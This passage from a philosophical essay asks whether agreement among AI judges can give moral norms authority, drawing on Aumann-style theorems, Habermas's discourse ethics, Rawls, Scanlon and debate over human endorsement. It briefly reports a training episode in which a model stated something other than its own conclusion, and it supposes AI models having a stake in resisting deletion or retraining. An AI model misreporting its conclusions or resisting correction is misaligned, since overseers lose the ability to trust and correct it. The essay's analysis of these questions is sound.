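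On another anti-realist view, the right answer is whatever people would endorse after informed reflection. What people would endorse is a fact about them, so the theorem applies. A developer could ask the judges what share of employees would want the man to report his colleague after hearing both sides. The judges might all settle on 60%, and the developer could check that figure by asking a group of employees who have heard both sides. But the developer must still decide whose endorsement counts and what answer the model should give when 40% disagree.

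Aaronson mentions that moral claims may be ambiguous, but replies that a common prior would also cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous sentence. This reply works if two judges are unsure what a developer means by "acceptable". It doesn't help if each judge uses the word for a different standard, because they are then estimating different quantities.

### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, studies agreement among agents that may start with different priors. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective f assigns every possible state of a task a number between 0 and 1, such as how well an outcome respects someone's privacy. The agents exchange messages and update, each from its own prior. They reach agreement if, for every objective f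 and every pair of agents i and k,

|agent i's expected value of f − agent k's expected value of f| ≤ ε,

with an overall probability of failure of at most δ.

An earlier version of the paper includes an upper bound on the cost. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proved that fully rational agents can reach agreement after a number of messages on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²),

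where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. For two agents and one objective, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). Aaronson's bound has no term for D, so the extra term reflects the cost of starting without a common prior. It can be very large, since a case with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion possible states.

Both versions of the paper also give a lower bound on the work needed to reach agreement. Once the number of objectives or agents is large enough, that work is substantial however rational the agents are and however much computing power they have. For example, if objectives are unrelated, so that agreeing about padded expenses reveals nothing about euthanasia or animal testing, the agents have to discuss each subject, and being cleverer doesn't reduce the number of subjects. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that people must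 agree on a smaller set of objectives or decide which ones come first.

That conclusion depends on whether a few principles explain most human value judgements. If they do, the number of separate objectives may be manageable, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they do. Agreement also remains possible despite the lower bound, because the upper bound guarantees that rational agents can reach it eventually. For a real panel, though, the upper bound is too loose to be informative. With nine judges, five objectives, and ε and δ both at 0.1, its second term alone is about six trillion messages.

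In the 2025 version, Nayebi proves that agents who start without a common prior can find one with high probability, however far apart they are. For judges who disagree about how much loyalty matters, adopting a common prior may be a moral compromise rather than a discovery, and the proof doesn't show that the compromise is a good one. If the agents have to narrow down their objectives first, someone must also decide which values to leave out.

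## Does agreement among AI systems give a norm any authority?

Aumann's theorem concerns agreement on an estimate of something, such as the day of a dinner. Agreement can also create a rule when people decide how to live together. Suppose the staff of a small firm meet to decide how to handle padded expense claims. They agree that anyone who notices one should talk to the colleague first, and report her only if she does it again. The firm had no rule for them to discover before the meeting. Their agreement is a large part of why the rule now binds them, and a stranger who worked out the same rule alone couldn't have imposed it on them.

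If a panel of AI judges unanimously favours the rule "talk to her first", their agreement might give a developer evidence that the rule is a good one, or it might give the rule some authority. Shared training and correlated errors weaken the evidence. Any authority would depend on who took part, what they had at stake and whether they could refuse.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) built a theory of morality, discourse ethics, around agreement of this kind. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) held that agreement on a factual claim is only a sign that the claim is true, while agreement on a moral norm helps to make the norm valid. In his view, people who agree on a moral norm are making a law for themselves, but they aren't purely inventing it, since they are convincing one another with reasons and may be mistaken.

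### What everyone affected could accept

Under Habermas's discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. A second principle, (U), specifies that they must jointly and without coercion accept the foreseeable effects that everybody following the norm would have on each person's interests and values.

At the firm, a junior employee might object that the colleague with the padded claims could be her own manager, who could punish her for raising it. If she can't reasonably be expected to accept that risk, the group has to change the rule, even if a large majority supports it. It might let junior staff go to someone else first.

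The agreement also has to rest on reasons rather than a bargain. If the sales team drops its objection in return for a bigger travel budget, Habermas would call the result a contract between self-interested parties. The AI negotiations that Anantaprayoon and colleagues rewarded could easily produce such contracts.

Discourse ethics covers fewer questions than a reward model does. Habermas separates questions of justice from questions about the good life, such as whether a student should leave university to care for a parent. He also separates justifying a norm from applying it to a case. Even perfect agreement that people should talk to colleagues first would not settle whether a particular person dealing with a particular colleague is an exception.

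The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives a sample of the rules for such a discussion, which he took from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No internal or external coercion may stop anyone from using these rights.

Participants must also assert only what they believe. Habermas thought that anyone who seriously argues already relies on such rules, since you can't try to convince someone by reasons alone while threatening her. He originally hoped to derive (U) from them. According to the encyclopedia, almost nobody thinks the derivation works, and he later presented (U) as a hypothesis. A developer who uses the theory is therefore relying on something contested, although the rules are plausible conditions for a fair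 discussion even without the derivation.

### Can a panel of models follow the rules?

Suppose five language models discuss the firm's rule. The first problem is access, because the developer has chosen the participants and none of them is an employee. A model told to speak for junior staff might well raise the point about retaliation, but the junior employee still hasn't taken part.

The models also have no known needs of their own at stake. A person who fears losing her job brings both information and a claim on the others. A model can describe the same fear, but it has no such claim because it has no job to lose. In Habermas's theory, the people who agree on a norm must also obey it, whereas an AI judge that votes for a norm of reporting colleagues will never work in the office where it applies.

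The freedom to question is easier to provide. Judges usually score answers against a rubric they cannot dispute, but a developer could ask them for objections and revise the rubric in response. The developer could still withdraw that freedom at any time.

Coercion is harder to deal with, because the developer that wants the verdict also shaped the judges. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, compares language models with genetically engineered people, who Habermas feared could never be the equals of their designers because the two could not exchange roles. Upbringing also shapes people without their consent, so unchosen dispositions can't be the whole problem. The developer's continuing control seems more serious. If a judge rejects the preferred rule, the developer can retrain it, replace it or rewrite its instructions. If the developer could have obtained agreement whatever the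 arguments were, that agreement doesn't show that the arguments were any good.

Because AI models can be copied, it is unclear what counts as one vote. Habermas requires each person's own yes or no, which nobody else can give for them. But a developer can run a thousand copies of one judge, and if each copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies decides the outcome. Counting each model once doesn't solve the problem, since two judges may be slightly different versions of the same model.

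The effective number of votes measures only how much evidence a panel provides, so it can't supply the right count. Identical twins who agree about everything provide little more evidence than one of them would, but they still get two votes in an election because each has to live under the result. If everyone must agree, extra copies of a supporter don't change the result, but a long list of approving models could still make a norm look more widely accepted than it is.

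### Are language models participants at all?

Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that such models aren't "communicative agents" in Habermas's sense. For Habermas, a person who speaks in order to reach an understanding claims that her words are true, that they are appropriate between her and her listeners, and that she means them. Her listeners can challenge each claim. If a colleague who padded her expenses says, "I'm sorry, I thought the policy allowed it," they can read the policy, ask whether an apology is enough, and see whether she keeps padding her expenses.

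Monti argues that a model can't stand behind its words in these ways. It has no direct experience of the world, no place in a shared social life and no inner states for its words to express. It also can't contest and change the guidelines its developers impose, such as a ban on a word. Monti therefore calls language models "linguistic machines", which perform well in conversation without being equal partners in it. On this view, a person may be convinced by a chatbot that isn't itself convinced of anything.

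The point about a shared social life seems the strongest. The argument about guidelines is weaker, because a model can write a good objection to a ban. It can't lift the ban, but neither can many employees. Monti's claim about sincerity may also go too far. The training episode with Claude Mythos 5.2 showed that a model can report something other than its own conclusion, which is enough for an ordinary kind of insincerity, whatever the model does or doesn't feel.

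Other writers treat Habermas's ideal as a training goal. A forum post, *The Ideal Speech Situation as a Tool for AI Ethical Reflection*, proposes that models learn to check their own contributions for sincerity, manipulation and sound reasons. It acknowledges that the difference in power between AI systems and people is a problem for equal participation, and that formalising sincerity would be extremely difficult. Another post, *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, would have a system justify its decisions to everyone affected, using internal sub-agents representing different perspectives. It leaves open how many sub-agents would be enough and how to stop them from settling into an empty consensus. Neither post reports an experiment.

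These proposals are compatible with much of Monti's argument. A model that avoids manipulation and gives honest reasons is a better partner for a person who is thinking something through, even if the model's own agreement gives a norm no authority. The internal sub-agents are harder to reconcile with Monti's position. Monti quotes Habermas's insistence that justifying a norm takes a real discourse rather than a hypothetical argument inside one mind, and five personas of one model look rather like such an argument.

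### Speaking for people who are absent

One could reply that the models don't need to be parties to the agreement, because they can represent the people who are. A lawyer can speak for her client even though she has no personal stake in his dispute and may never have lived a life like his.

Habermas's theory gives this reply some support. Nobody can gather everyone a norm affects, especially if they include people not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he therefore has to let participants imagine themselves in other people's positions and argue on their behalf. In the extreme case, two people could speak for everyone. Critics conclude that a real dialogue then hardly differs from one person thinking carefully. If two managers may imagine the junior employee's objection, it's hard to see why a model trained on many accounts of office life may not do the same.

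A lawyer has authority to speak for a client because he appoints her, tells her what he wants, and can correct or dismiss her, not because she is good at imagining what he wants. She also can't work for the other side. AI judges take their instructions from a developer, whose customers may include the employers whose interests are at issue. Calling the models representatives assumes that they describe people's interests faithfully and that those people have in some way authorised them. A developer could make the representation more credible by letting employees read, correct and withdraw what a model has argued on their behalf.

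### Contracts that nobody signed

A more radical reply is that moral agreement never needed actual participants. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own wealth, talents or idea of a good life. These people are imaginary, and because they have the same information and reason in the same way, Rawls noted that we can study the choice through any one of them. It would be odd to object that AI judges have no needs of their own, or that someone designed them, when the same is true of Rawls's parties. Copying the parties makes no difference because the argument doesn't depend on how many there are.

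T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), suggests using models to search for objections. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, so one good objection can defeat a principle. If 999 judges approve of "talk to her first" and one notices the danger of retaliation, the developer should look at the objection and ignore the score, because averaging the verdicts would throw away the most useful result.

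However, these theories don't give the panel's agreement any authority of its own. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract and can't bind anyone. Any force it has comes from the reasons people would agree. When five models work out what people behind the veil would choose, they are attempting a philosophical problem, and their answer could be as wrong as a student's. One also has to assume that models can tell a reasonable objection from an unreasonable one, which is itself a value judgement.

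Habermas also objected to Rawls that a theorist who designs society's basic norms takes over a job that belongs to citizens. The objection applies with some force to AI judges, because a company would control the design of the norms.

### Predicting what people would accept

The most practical reply is that models might instead simulate a discussion to predict how real people would respond. When the United States revised its rules for allocating donor kidneys, the consultation was open to everyone affected, and the process took 20 years. A developer needs guidance on thousands of norms much sooner. Since (D) concerns what people could agree to, a reliable prediction would be relevant evidence even for a follower of Habermas.

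The prediction has to be right about the people who would object, and average accuracy can hide errors about them. Suppose a hundred employees would live under the rule, and only one, a junior employee, has a good reason to reject it. A simulation that predicts acceptance from everyone is right about 99% of the employees but wrong about whether anyone has a good reason to reject the rule. The people it misses may also be those whose circumstances seldom appear in the training text.

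The simulation must also predict how people would change their minds after hearing the arguments. The experiments so far give little reason to be confident that it can. Shu's judges became almost unanimous with little sign of persuasion, so simulated discussions may greatly overstate how much real people would come to agree.

Even a perfect prediction of what people would agree to might not replace asking them. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would consent still has to ask her, because the decision is hers. If she is unconscious, her doctors may have to rely on the best available account of what she would want. By the same reasoning, the case for using simulated agreement to guide training is strongest when nobody can be asked, as with future generations or a prompt that nobody foresaw, and much weaker when the developer could have asked people but chose to save the money.

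### Agreement through a machine

The Habermas Machine asks people for their views, but they never talk to one another. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in his reply on the Communications of the ACM blog, denies that this is deliberation. He imagines citizens in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. They may find wording that everyone can support without learning to trust or respect each other, or facing their underlying conflict. He points out that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure how participants' attitudes to one another changed. Participants also tended to see the machine's statements as more neutral than a human mediator's, which could make participants less critical of them.

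Separation also has an advantage, because people may speak more openly when nobody in the group can judge them. In Tessler and colleagues' surveys, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt pressured to adopt one. This answers part of Sætra's objection, but people can learn what others think without coming to respect them.

The machine only partly satisfies Habermas's rules, because participants can state their needs and reject the result but can't question one another directly. How much this matters probably depends on the purpose. A committee that needs an agreed text may manage without much trust between its members, while neighbours in a long quarrel may not. Sætra's objection is stronger against a panel of only AI judges, because no affected person can refuse the wording.

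### Human endorsement as the test

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argued in *Human-AI Complementarity* that human judgement is essential to alignment by definition, because people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI on questions of human values. They later clarified that they didn't mean people's quick answers. In their view, an AI's action isn't in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for reflection.

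A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues objected that people give different answers in different contexts, sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them, and might even prefer an AI's verdict. He added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system that a capable enough AI could predict, and that the committee wouldn't have to meet if the prediction were accurate.

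Bridgers and colleagues asked in response how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. They argued that checking it requires some form of human input, and that the checks must continue because values change. They proposed that selected people deliberate on a series of questions, and that an AI turn their answers into a draft constitution with examples of how it would apply. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier statements.

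The two sides are partly discussing different stages. The commenter may be right about what an accurate prediction would make unnecessary, while Bridgers and colleagues are right that people are needed to establish whether a prediction is accurate. But the definition Bridgers and colleagues give excludes only actions that no human would endorse, and some people would endorse each of the answers about padded expenses. It doesn't determine whose endorsement counts or how many people are enough. Someone must also decide which conditions for reflection are best, and the commenter noted that people's conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed the argument. The definition concerns alignment with human values, so it also leaves open whether those values are right.

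The evidence for combining human and AI judgement comes from questions of fact. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that combining human and AI ratings worked better for fact-checking than using either alone. Members of the team have since left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit. In their announcement, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, they write that most research on overseeing AI uses language models in place of human judges, partly because this is cheaper and faster. A commenter asked how they would define good judgement in areas such as cultural bias, where reasonable people disagree. Any test based on endorsement would raise the same question.

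### If AI systems had interests of their own

This would partly change if AI systems had interests, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. A norm about when a company may delete or retrain a model would then affect the model itself. The discourse principle covers everyone affected, so the model's objection would matter, whether it spoke for itself or someone spoke for it. The model would have a say over that norm, but not the right to decide for employees what they should do about padded expenses.

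Some of the earlier problems would get worse if AI systems had interests. Retraining a judge that objects is already a way to get a convenient verdict, but it could then also silence someone with a real complaint. A thousand copies of a system might have a thousand claims, so anyone with enough computing power could create a majority. Giving each copy less weight would prevent this, but it would abandon the equal standing that discourse ethics requires.

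People would also need a way to tell whether a model's stated needs were real. Its words alone would be poor evidence, because a model playing a character at a user's request can plead for its survival, and a developer can train a model to deny having any needs.
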